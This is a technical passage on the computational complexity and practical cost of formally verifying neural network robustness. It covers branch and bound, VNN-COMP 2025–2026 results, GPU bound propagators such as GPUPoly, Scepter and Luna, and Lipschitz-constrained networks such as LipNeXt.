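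A better algorithm might confine the rapid growth in running time to d. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in f(d) · Nᶜ steps, where N is the length of the input, f can be any function and the exponent c does not depend on d. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, for example, 2ᵈN² is about a billion, while Nᵈ is 10³⁰. Some questions about networks are tractable in this sense, such as whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two inputs to the same output, which takes (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial.

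Verification is very probably not fixed-parameter tractable in d. The evidence uses the *W-hierarchy*, a series of problem classes W[1], W[2] and so on, which most theorists believe contain problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. The defining problem is to decide whether a logic circuit can output "true" when exactly k of its inputs are on. For W[t], any path through the circuit may pass through at most t gates with three or more inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an L-layer network's output ever exceeds zero is W[L − 1]-hard in d, meaning at least as hard as every problem in W[L − 1].

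Their proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph whose nodes fall into k groups. The question is whether one can pick a node from each group so that all k are linked to one another. The network has one input per group and works as follows:

1. Every node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property.
2. For each input, three ReLUs per node produce a narrow spike of height 1 at that node's number. An input therefore earns a point by selecting a node in its group.
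3. For each pair of inputs, similar spikes appear wherever their sum matches a linked pair of nodes. Two inputs earn a point if they select linked nodes.

With three groups, the output reaches 3 + 3 = 6 if three suitable nodes exist, and otherwise it is at most 5. The network has as many inputs as there are groups, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification, with the number of inputs as the parameter, would also give a fixed-parameter algorithm for this graph problem, which is W[1]-hard.

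A stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, gives a limit on running time. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. If it is true, then for any fixed depth the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d. Froese and colleagues therefore call the enumeration of regions essentially optimal, but the theorem does not exclude an algorithm with a smaller constant in the exponent. An algorithm that took n^(d/3) steps would need 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰ in the example.

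The problem is also NP-hard even with a single input when the number of layers can grow, and under the same hypothesis the exponent must grow in proportion to L.

### What the worst case implies for trained networks

If P ≠ NP, every certifier that always finishes in polynomial time must fail to prove some robust networks robust, and every complete certifier must take longer than polynomial time on some networks. These results do not predict how long verifying a particular trained network will take. The hard cases have weights that encode a formula or a graph, and there is no evident reason for ordinary training to produce such weights.

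Verification tools can solve even encoded formulas when they are small. The formulas in the competition's 3-SAT benchmark have up to 100 variables, and so up to about 10³⁰ assignments. Four tools solved all 100 instances, with a limit of about 100 seconds each.

Conversely, modifying a network's weights can make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, does this by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones.

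### Mixed-integer programs

One way to get an exact answer is to give each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

If a = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so a general mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi can find the exact worst-case margin. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. The solver first solves this relaxation, which is a linear program, and then fixes the variables to 0 or 1, one at a time.

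This can be slow because the solver may have to solve a linear program for every case it examines. On the ten-layer example network, solving one would take roughly as much computation as 20,000 forward passes, although solvers can reuse some work between similar programs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

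### Branch and bound

For larger networks, verifiers run their own search, usually with linear bounds that take less computation. The method is called branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this subproblem needs no more work.
2. If it is not, look for a counterexample, for instance with PGD. If the attack finds one, the network is not robust and the search ends.
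3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Repeat the steps for each.

Let T(U) be the largest possible number of subproblems with U unstable neurons. A split leaves at most U − 1 unstable neurons on each side, so

$$T(U) = 1 + 2\,T(U-1), \qquad T(0)=1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T(U) = 2^{U+1}-1.$$

Splitting on all U unstable neurons produces a tree of subproblems, 2ᵁ of which have no unstable neurons left. The network is linear on each of those, so a linear program gives the exact minimum. The total running time of the search is the number of subproblems in the tree times the time to compute one bound.

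Suppose one bound takes 50 forward passes on the example network. With 20 unstable neurons, the full search has about 2 million subproblems and takes 940 trillion multiply-adds. A processor that performs 10 trillion per second would finish in a minute and a half. With 40 unstable neurons, the same processor would need about three years.

The search is practical only if it can discard most subproblems early. The two-input network from the discussion of linear bounds shows how. Its output is f = −2h₃ + h₄, where z₃ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ and z₄ = 2h₁ + h₂. At ε = 2, the true minimum of f is −33, and three neurons are unstable. Suppose the task is to prove that f > −34. Even with linear programs for every neuron, the lower bound on f is only −36.75, so the verifier has to split.

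- **Third neuron off.** Here f = z₄, which is never negative, so this case is finished.
- **Third neuron on.** Here f = −6h₁ + 5h₂. The best linear bound is still −36.75, so the verifier splits the first neuron as well.
- **Third on, first off.** Here f = 5h₂, which is never negative.
- **Third and first on.** Here f = −6z₁ + 5h₂. A lower line of slope 0.3 for h₂ makes the terms in x₂ cancel and gives f ≥ −16.5x₁ ≥ −33.

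The proof takes five subproblems, including the original one, out of a possible 15. Splitting the second neuron before the first would take nine. Verifiers therefore put considerable effort into choosing which neuron to split.

The bounds must also account for each split. With the third neuron on and the second off, f = −6h₁. If the verifier sets h₂ to zero but otherwise ignores the condition z₂ ≤ 0, the bound falls to −42, below the bound before the split. But because z₂ ≤ 0, any lower bound on f + βz₂ with β ≥ 0 is also a lower bound on f. With β = 0.875, the bound returns to −36.75. β-CROWN adds such a term for every split neuron, and α,β-CROWN tunes these multipliers along with the slopes α.

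Each extra level of the search can double the number of subproblems, so a tighter bound that takes a thousand times as much computation can still be worth using if it ends the search about ten levels earlier. α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds further by adding constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states.

A verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, while doing the same for 3,072 inputs gives 2³⁰⁷². The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

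### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its developers had added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of subproblems that are already proved safe and tightens the intermediate bounds. On networks used to prove that a controller is stable, this cut both the size of the search and the running time by more than half. The top two tools both compute their bounds with α-CROWN, according to LeCates and Wu (2026) in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

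In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The average time limit was 141 seconds. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. PyRAT solved 79%.

The table compares α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. Some time limits are averages.

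| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit (seconds) | α,β-CROWN solved (%) | SuperSimple solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 100 | 49.5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 76.2 |
| Malware classification | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 80.0 | 16.5 |
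| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 88.5 | 17.5 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 61.5 | none |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 | 100 | none |

Verifying a property of the aircraft networks once took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within the time limit.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network, but only 123 of 200 for the small transformers. Some of the VGG-16 properties let the attacker change only one pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

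Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Branching probably explains much of this difference. However, SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet benchmarks also excluded images that plain CROWN could verify. The percentages therefore describe results on difficult selections and are not certified accuracies.

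Another benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

A reported proof can also be wrong. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, so other tools were unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also received ten penalties on two other benchmarks for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. The competition results cannot establish whether its transformer proofs are correct.

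### Certified networks that outrun the verifier

Networks trained for certification can still be hard to verify exactly. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks with MTL-IBP, which combines an attack with interval bounds, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Kaulen then chose 60 instances for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 with an average limit of 360 seconds per instance, and no other tool solved more than 33.

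The time-outs make it difficult to compare the networks' robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard seven-layer network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of runs timing out. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% of runs timing out. Since an image without a verdict may or may not be robust, the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

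## Measured time and memory

On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN takes about 3,200 times as many multiply-adds as interval propagation, but only 19 times as long on a graphics processor. An operation count doesn't account for how well a calculation suits the processor or whether its data fits in memory.

In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) timed several certifiers on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The table gives some of their results in milliseconds per image. DeepPoly gives the same bounds as CROWN on these networks. VGG-16 classifies ImageNet photographs, and the other networks classify CIFAR-10 images.

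| Network | Neurons | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 100 | 410 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.072 |
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 6,144 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 6.3 |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 79 | 86 | 8,017 |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | 117 | 132 | 45,465 |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 129 | 156 | 189,889 |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 2,381 | 2,396 | 908,540 |

For the network of width 1,024, DeepPoly needs about 54 billion multiply-adds per image. An A100 can perform roughly 10 trillion per second in single precision, so at full speed this would take 5.4 milliseconds, close to the measured 6.3 milliseconds. Interval propagation needs 17 million, which would take about 2 microseconds at full speed, but it took 340 microseconds. Most of that time probably goes to copying data and starting each operation. This fixed overhead would also explain why CROWN-IBP takes little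 longer than interval propagation. It matters less for DeepPoly on large networks, where DeepPoly takes hundreds of times as long as interval propagation.

### Why matrix products run fast

A forward pass on one image multiplies each weight matrix by a vector, so the processor must fetch each weight from memory for a single multiply-add. An A100 can fetch about 500 billion single-precision numbers per second but can perform about 20 times as many multiply-adds, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

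Bounding a layer of n neurons instead requires multiplying one n × n matrix by another. This takes n³ multiply-adds on only 2n² numbers, so the processor can load small blocks of both matrices and reuse each number many times. At n = 1,000, the matrix product has 1,000 times as many multiply-adds as the matrix-vector product but takes only about 50 times as long.

A forward pass on 100 images at once uses each weight 100 times, which removes most of this difference. Operation counts are therefore a better guide to training, which processes images in large batches, than to certifying a single image.

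### The size of a coefficient matrix

A forward pass stores only the n values of the current layer, while a backward pass that bounds a whole layer stores n coefficients for each of n neurons. The table is based on an assumed four bytes per number and 10 trillion multiply-adds per second.

| Width | Values of one layer | One coefficient matrix | Time for one matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 KB | 4 MB | 0.1 milliseconds |
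| 10,000 | 40 KB | 400 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| 100,000 | 400 KB | 40 GB | 100 seconds |

A straightforward implementation of CROWN keeps the old coefficients in memory while it computes the new ones, with separate coefficients for lower and upper bounds. The resulting four matrices take 160 GB at a width of 100,000, twice the memory of an 80 GB A100. Running out of memory stops the calculation rather than slowing it. Lyu and colleagues, whose GPU had too little memory for CROWN, report that it took about half an hour per CIFAR-10 image on a CPU.

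In a fully connected network, the weight matrices are as large as the coefficient matrices, so certifying one image may only multiply memory use by a small factor. In a convolutional network, the filters are much smaller than the coefficient matrices. The first two convolutional layers of VGG-16 each have 64 channels of 224 × 224, or 3.2 million neurons. The filters between them contain 36,864 weights and take up 147 KB, while a full coefficient matrix between the same two layers would take up 41 TB.

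### Leaving out zeros and stable neurons

Almost all of those 41 terabytes would be zeros. With 3 × 3 filters, each neuron depends on only 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 neurons in the layer before, so the coefficients that can be nonzero take up 7.4 GB. This is still far more memory than the filters take up. Every position in the image shares the same filter weights, but the slopes of the ReLU lines differ from neuron to neuron, so after one ReLU each position needs its own coefficients.

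Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, use this structure in GPUPoly, an implementation of DeepPoly. For each neuron, the program calculates which window of an earlier layer can affect it. If the window is W neurons wide, the filters f wide and the stride s, the window one layer further back has width

$$(W-1)\,s + f.$$

With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, the window is 3 neurons wide after one layer and widens by 2 with each further layer. GPUPoly packs the coefficients in each window into a small dense matrix, so the processor can still use fast matrix products. As with CNN-Cert, the saving shrinks with depth. After five layers the window is 11 × 11, which is 12% of a 32 × 32 image, and after 16 layers it can cover the whole image.

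If the coefficients still don't fit in memory, GPUPoly processes them in groups of rows. Each row belongs to a different neuron and doesn't depend on other rows in the same layer. Smaller groups therefore use less memory and require no extra multiply-adds, but very small groups would leave part of the processor idle.

GPUPoly also runs interval propagation first and skips the backward pass for any neuron this shows to be stable. During the backward passes, it keeps checking the remaining neurons and drops each one as soon as it is shown to be stable. If only 90 of the 9,000 neurons in the example network were unstable, spread evenly over the layers, CROWN's intermediate bounds would take about 80 forward passes instead of 8,000.

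The time saved by skipping stable neurons depends on how the network was trained. Singh and colleagues timed two ResNet18 networks with the same architecture, and so the same operation count. Skipping stable neurons cut the time from 8.0 seconds to 0.15 for a network with certified training, but only from 8.4 seconds to 5.0 for a PGD-trained network, even though its perturbation radius was 25 times smaller. On a ResNet34 with certified training, skipping cut GPUPoly's time from 492 seconds to 0.41.

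The benefit of GPUPoly's tighter bounds also depends on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP on images that the networks classified correctly. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, GPUPoly proved 8,885 of 9,901 images robust at a radius of 8/255, with a median time of 0.27 seconds. CROWN-IBP took 0.3 milliseconds and proved none robust. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP, GPUPoly took 14 times as long as CROWN-IBP and proved 3,298 images robust, while CROWN-IBP proved 3,289.

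Unlike most bound propagators, GPUPoly guarantees that rounding errors cannot invalidate its proofs. It stores an interval for each coefficient and rounds the two ends in opposite directions. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

### Scepter

At each step of a backward pass, a certification program normally has to determine which coefficients can be nonzero, how to store them and which operation to run next. The CPU does this work while the GPU is idle, then repeats it for the next image.

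Most of these decisions depend only on the network's architecture. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has seven inputs in a row, five hidden neurons and three outputs, connected by two convolutions with filters of width 3. Each output depends on three neighbouring hidden neurons and therefore on five neighbouring inputs. The layer sizes and filter widths determine which neurons each output depends on, whatever the weights are.

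Their program, Scepter, makes these decisions in advance:

1. It goes through the certifier's steps for a given architecture, keeping track of the position and shape of each block of coefficients but not of its values.
2. It records the numerical operations that the certifier will need, in order.
3. A compiler merges operations where it can and avoids storing some intermediate results.
4. The finished program can then run on any weights and any input region, as long as the architecture and the batch size stay the same.

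Some certifiers check which coefficients are nonzero before deciding what to substitute next. Scepter instead substitutes every term that the architecture allows to be nonzero. The extra terms have coefficients of zero, so they don't change the result. Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the bounds equal those of the original certifier.

Tests of eight certifiers on 44 networks had a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. For DeepPoly, Scepter was on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, and 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly. auto_LiRPA also needed 1.4 times as much memory as Scepter and left the graphics processor idle for 14 times as long.

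Scepter's advantage over auto_LiRPA fell from 8.5 times on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons to about 2 times on those with 100,000 to a million. This would be expected if Scepter mainly removes fixed overhead. Its advantage over GPUPoly grew with network size, from 6.0 to 9.3 times. GPUPoly's protection against rounding errors may account for part of that gap.

In a separate test on ten networks, planning ahead made DeepPoly 10.6 times as fast as in Neuton, the system that Scepter builds on, and adding the compiler made it another 1.8 times as fast. The compiler alone slowed Neuton by a factor of at least 2.2, because it could not follow the decisions between the numerical operations.

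Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis in 190 seconds on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and in 909 seconds on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. None of the other DeepPoly programs completed it on either network. The largest network that any of them could analyze was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons.

### Completing an analysis and proving a property

The perturbation radii in these two runs were tiny, 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If the radii use the usual scale from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single step goes far outside the region, so the region contains no other ordinary image file. Singh and colleagues report that Scepter certified both networks at these radii, while α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

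DeepPoly's operation count doesn't depend on the radius unless the program skips stable neurons. Scepter could therefore also finish the analysis at 8/255 in about the same time, but the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything. A run can also finish without proving anything in tests of Luna, a bound propagator that LeCates and Wu released in March 2026. They count a run as finished if it returns bounds within the time limit, even if the verdict is "unknown".

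Computing bounds faster can still lead to more proofs when a verifier splits the input region into many smaller ones. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, with a time limit of 25 seconds per property. The verifier proved all 80 within 19 seconds each when it used Scepter to compute the bounds, but only 12 when it used auto_LiRPA. Scepter processed about 5.4 times as many regions per second, which is enough to halve every region two more times. Many of the properties evidently needed only a little more splitting than auto_LiRPA could do in time.

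On another set of 36 control problems, Scepter was 3.4 times as fast on those that both programs solved, but it solved only one more than the other program (33 compared with 32). The remaining problems may need much more splitting, or tighter bounds.

### Dividing the work between processors

When a calculation doesn't fit on one graphics processor, several can share it. For a fully connected network, the memory needed to certify one image is roughly

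$$(L + C)\,n^2$$

numbers, where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two methods from the training of large models to reduce this.

**Tensor parallelism** divides the weights and coefficients among P processors, so each processor needs about 1/P of the memory. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, using two processors cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on each. To limit communication, the program uses interval bounds for neurons inside the divided layers. This loosens the output bounds, and the effect grew rapidly with depth. For MNIST networks of width 256, the output bounds hardly changed with two layers, but shifted by up to 5.6 with four and up to 792 with six. The bounds remain valid, but errors of several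 hundred would almost certainly make them useless.

**Fully sharded data parallelism** divides only the stored weights. Each processor collects a complete weight matrix just before using it and discards it afterwards, while the coefficient matrices stay whole. Each processor then needs about

$$\Bigl(\frac{L}{P} + 1 + C\Bigr)\,n^2$$

numbers, and the bounds are identical to those from a single processor. For wide networks with four to eight layers, peak memory on two processors was 34% to 39% lower.

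Dividing the weights explains only a small part of that saving. In the four-layer network of width 4,096, the weights take up at most 270 MB, so halving them saves at most 135 MB per processor, but peak memory fell by 1,273 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest that the single-processor version holds extra data that the divided version avoids. A better-written program might therefore achieve most of the saving on one processor.

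When the verifier used branch and bound, α-CROWN's slopes took up most of the memory, rather than the weights or the coefficients. α-CROWN needs separate slopes for the unstable neurons in every subproblem, and the verifier processes thousands of subproblems at once. For a six-layer network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB in a batch of 4,096 subproblems. Dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory. Reducing the batch to 512 subproblems lowered the peak from 1,537 MB to 212 MB, though smaller batches may use the processor less efficiently. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes among processors next. They tested only two processors, so it is unclear how well either method works with more.

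### Luna and the cost of starting up

Luna computes interval, CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and is written in C++ rather than Python, which auto_LiRPA uses. Like GPUPoly, Luna starts with an interval pass and runs backward passes only for unstable neurons. On benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, LeCates and Wu found that Luna's bounds were about as tight as auto_LiRPA's. With a graphics processor, both programs finished every instance, and Luna was generally two to three times as fast.

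Much of this difference comes from starting the program. On two tiny networks, Luna took 0.53 seconds in total and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. On the competition's sentence-classification networks, without a graphics processor, Luna averaged 0.47 seconds per instance and auto_LiRPA 5.10, so startup accounts for nearly all of the gap. A verifier that starts once and then certifies thousands of images would gain much less. On the larger CIFAR-100 networks, Luna saves time in the calculation itself, averaging 13.3 seconds on a graphics processor compared with 25.4 for auto_LiRPA.

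### Constant factors and growth rates

Faster processors, better compilers and a faster programming language reduce the time by some factor but don't change how it grows with network size. Scepter's measurements are consistent with this, since DeepPoly's time grew 5.7-fold from ResNet18 to ResNet34 and GPUPoly's grew 5.1-fold. Dividing the work among P processors also makes it at most P times as fast. Such gains allow only modest increases in width. In a fully connected network, DeepPoly's time grows as n³ and its memory as n². A program ten times as fast can therefore handle layers 2.2 times as wide in the same time, and ten times the memory allows layers 3.2 times as wide.

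Using the windows in convolutional networks makes the number of coefficients grow in proportion to the number of neurons in a layer instead of its square. This holds for a fixed depth, filter size and number of channels, as long as the windows are much smaller than the image. Processing a fixed number of rows at a time has a similar effect on the memory for coefficients in any network, but does not change the number of operations.

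The effect of skipping stable neurons depends on how many unstable ones remain as the network grows. If their share of all neurons stays fixed, the computation still grows as n³, but with a smaller constant factor. If their number stays fixed, the backward passes grow as n², like a forward pass. Which case applies depends on the architecture, training and the perturbation radius.

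## Choosing a defence at scale

The table below compares the main attacks and certifiers by the computation they need per input. It also includes two defences that do not propagate bounds: Lipschitz-constrained networks, which have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change, and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input.

| Method | Growth | Forward passes, example network | Guarantee |
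|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-constrained network | Ln² | 1 | Proof, for ℓ2 changes |
| Intervals | Ln² | 2 | Proof or no verdict |
| Loss fusion with intervals | Ln² | 3 | Upper bound on the loss |
| CROWN-IBP | KLn² | 11 | Proof or no verdict |
| PGD, 20 steps | hLn² | 40 | None |
| Fast-Lin with 50 random projections | rL²n² | 250 | Estimate only |
| LBP | Ln²d | 1,780 | Proof or no verdict |
| Fast-Lin | L²n³ | 4,000 | Proof or no verdict |
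| CROWN | L²n³ | 8,000 | Proof or no verdict |
| Randomized smoothing, 10,000 samples | SLn² | 10,000 | Proof with a small chance of error, mainly for ℓ2 |
| Linear programs for every neuron | tL²n⁴ | 160 million | Proof or no verdict |
| Semidefinite program, first-order solver | tLn² | 40 per iteration | Proof or no verdict |
| Branch and bound | up to 2ᵁ⁺¹ bounds | depends on U | Proof or counterexample |

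Here h is the number of attack steps, r the number of projections, S the number of noisy samples, t the number of solver iterations and U the number of unstable neurons. Formulas that omit d apply when d is about as large as n.

In their survey, Li and colleagues give the complexity of computing linear bounds as O(Ln³), one factor of L less than in the table. Their formula fits variants that substitute back through a fixed number of layers, such as Relaxed-CROWN.

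### The argument from cost

A simple argument for training with fast bounds has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training evaluates the defence on every example it visits.
2. The budget allows only a few forward passes per visit.
3. Therefore, only methods that cost little more than a forward pass can train large networks.

Suppose training visits 10 million examples, which is 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The hardware performs 10¹⁴ multiply-adds per second, about as many as ten A100 processors at full speed. The network has ten weight matrices and ten classes, and its input is as wide as its hidden layers.

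| Method | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| CROWN-IBP | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| PGD, 10 steps | 18 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Fast-Lin with 50 random projections | 4 minutes | 6 hours |
| Fast-Lin | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |
| CROWN | 2 hours | 2,000 hours |

Differentiating a bound to update the weights would roughly triple the certifiers' running times. At width 10,000, CROWN would then take about eight months and interval bound propagation nine minutes. With ten classes, CROWN-IBP needs no more computation than ordinary adversarial training.

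Both premises have exceptions. Liu and colleagues run the certifier on only a sample of the examples in each training batch. Training for randomized smoothing usually uses noisy images and computes no certificates.

A given budget allows fewer passes through a larger network. In one day, the same hardware could compute CROWN bounds for widths up to about 2,300 and interval bounds for widths up to about 220,000. At width 50, all 10 million CROWN bounds would take about a second.

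Full linear bounds are therefore impractical as a training loss for very wide networks. PGD, intervals, CROWN-IBP, Lipschitz constraints and smoothing are all practical during training, so the choice among them depends on accuracy, the kind of perturbation and the guarantee that users need.

### Certifying after training

A slow certifier may be practical if it runs only on the finished network. At width 10,000, CROWN would take two hours to certify 10,000 test images, a thousandth of the time it would take during training. Some of the best certified networks, including those trained with MTL-IBP, already rely on slow certification after training.

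However, a slow certifier helps only if training has made the network certifiable, and PGD training often does not. Li and colleagues explain that networks trained for smoothing classify noisy images well but may have many unstable neurons, which makes linear bounds loose, while networks trained on linear bounds are hard to certify by smoothing. Developers therefore need to choose the certifier before training, even if they run it only at the end.

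Certification may also have to be repeated for each new image, because results on a test set show how often a certifier succeeds on typical images but do not certify the next image a user sends. Suppose a service receives a million images a day and needs a certificate for each. At width 10,000, the hardware in the example would take 18 seconds to certify a day's images with intervals, 25 hours with smoothing using 10,000 samples, and 200 hours with CROWN. The service would therefore need nine such installations to keep up using CROWN.

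### Accuracy and tighter bounds

Another objection is that training on fast bounds reduces accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for AD-CERT. If loose bounds caused this drop, training on tighter bounds should recover some of the accuracy.

Liu and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with their own method, which combines PGD and linear bounds, on MNIST networks with five layers. They trained one version on CROWN-style bounds, which take O(L²n³) operations, and another on looser bounds that take O(Ln²d). They then used a complete certifier to measure the percentage of test images on which each network was not robust.

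| Radius | CROWN-IBP | Linear bounds, O(Ln²d) | Linear bounds, O(L²n³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.90 | 3.58 | 3.52 |
| 0.2 | 7.25 | 7.05 | 7.09 |
| 0.3 | 11.28 | 11.42 | 11.34 |
| 0.4 | 18.58 | 21.02 | 20.12 |

The linear methods do slightly better at small radii and worse at large ones. The extra computation in the more expensive linear method changes the result by less than 0.1 points up to a radius of 0.3. Another team trained the CROWN-IBP networks with a different loss and schedule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound. Still, it gives little reason to expect that spending more computation on bounds would restore the lost accuracy. The earlier results on interval training also suggest that a loss that is easy to optimise can matter more than a tight bound.

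### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A network has Lipschitz constant C if moving its input by a Euclidean distance ε never moves its vector of scores by more than Cε. An attacker does best by lowering the correct score and raising a rival's by the same amount, which shrinks the margin by at most √2 Cε. The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of

$$R = \frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y} f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,C}.$$

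The constant C is the same for every input and every radius. After one forward pass, computing the certificate only requires comparing the scores and doing a division, so the number of classes hardly affects the running time.

A small valid value of C is hard to find. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so most methods multiply the layers' constants instead. A weight matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The product is often far too large, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. If each of ten matrices can at most double a vector's length, the product is 1,024, even if no input grows by nearly that much.

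Semidefinite programs can give tighter values. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, include such a program in training, but the computation it requires grows with the cube of the total number of neurons. For the 9,000 hidden neurons of the example network, that is about 730 billion multiply-adds, or 81,000 forward passes, ignoring constant factors. They also propose a faster version that treats each layer separately. The best value for each layer is then the square of its largest stretch, which leads back to the ordinary product and loses the joint program's extra tightness.

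Another approach is to design the network so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is a tight bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a stack of orthogonal matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Most earlier networks of this kind computed their orthogonal matrices from unconstrained parameters at every training step, which is slow.

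*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly, multiplying each by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative). This exponential is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Training steps are small, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough. This adds at most five matrix products per update. Rounding and truncation errors build up, so once per epoch it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

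A matrix product takes n³ multiply-adds, but training updates each matrix only once per batch, and the network applies the matrix at every position in every image. With 1,000 images per batch, 100 positions per image and a width of n = 4,096, the five products add about 0.2n² multiply-adds per use of the matrix. Ordinary training takes 3n², so the overhead is about 7%.

LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions. A filter that slides over a single channel preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Removing the shifts lowered its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%.

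The table gives results on ImageNet, with separate networks trained for each of the two ℓ2 radii. Accuracies are in per cent, and times are for a machine with eight H100 processors. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 18.8 | 14.2 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
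| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | – | – | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, extra synthetic data | 86 million | – | – | – | 52.3 | 40.7 |
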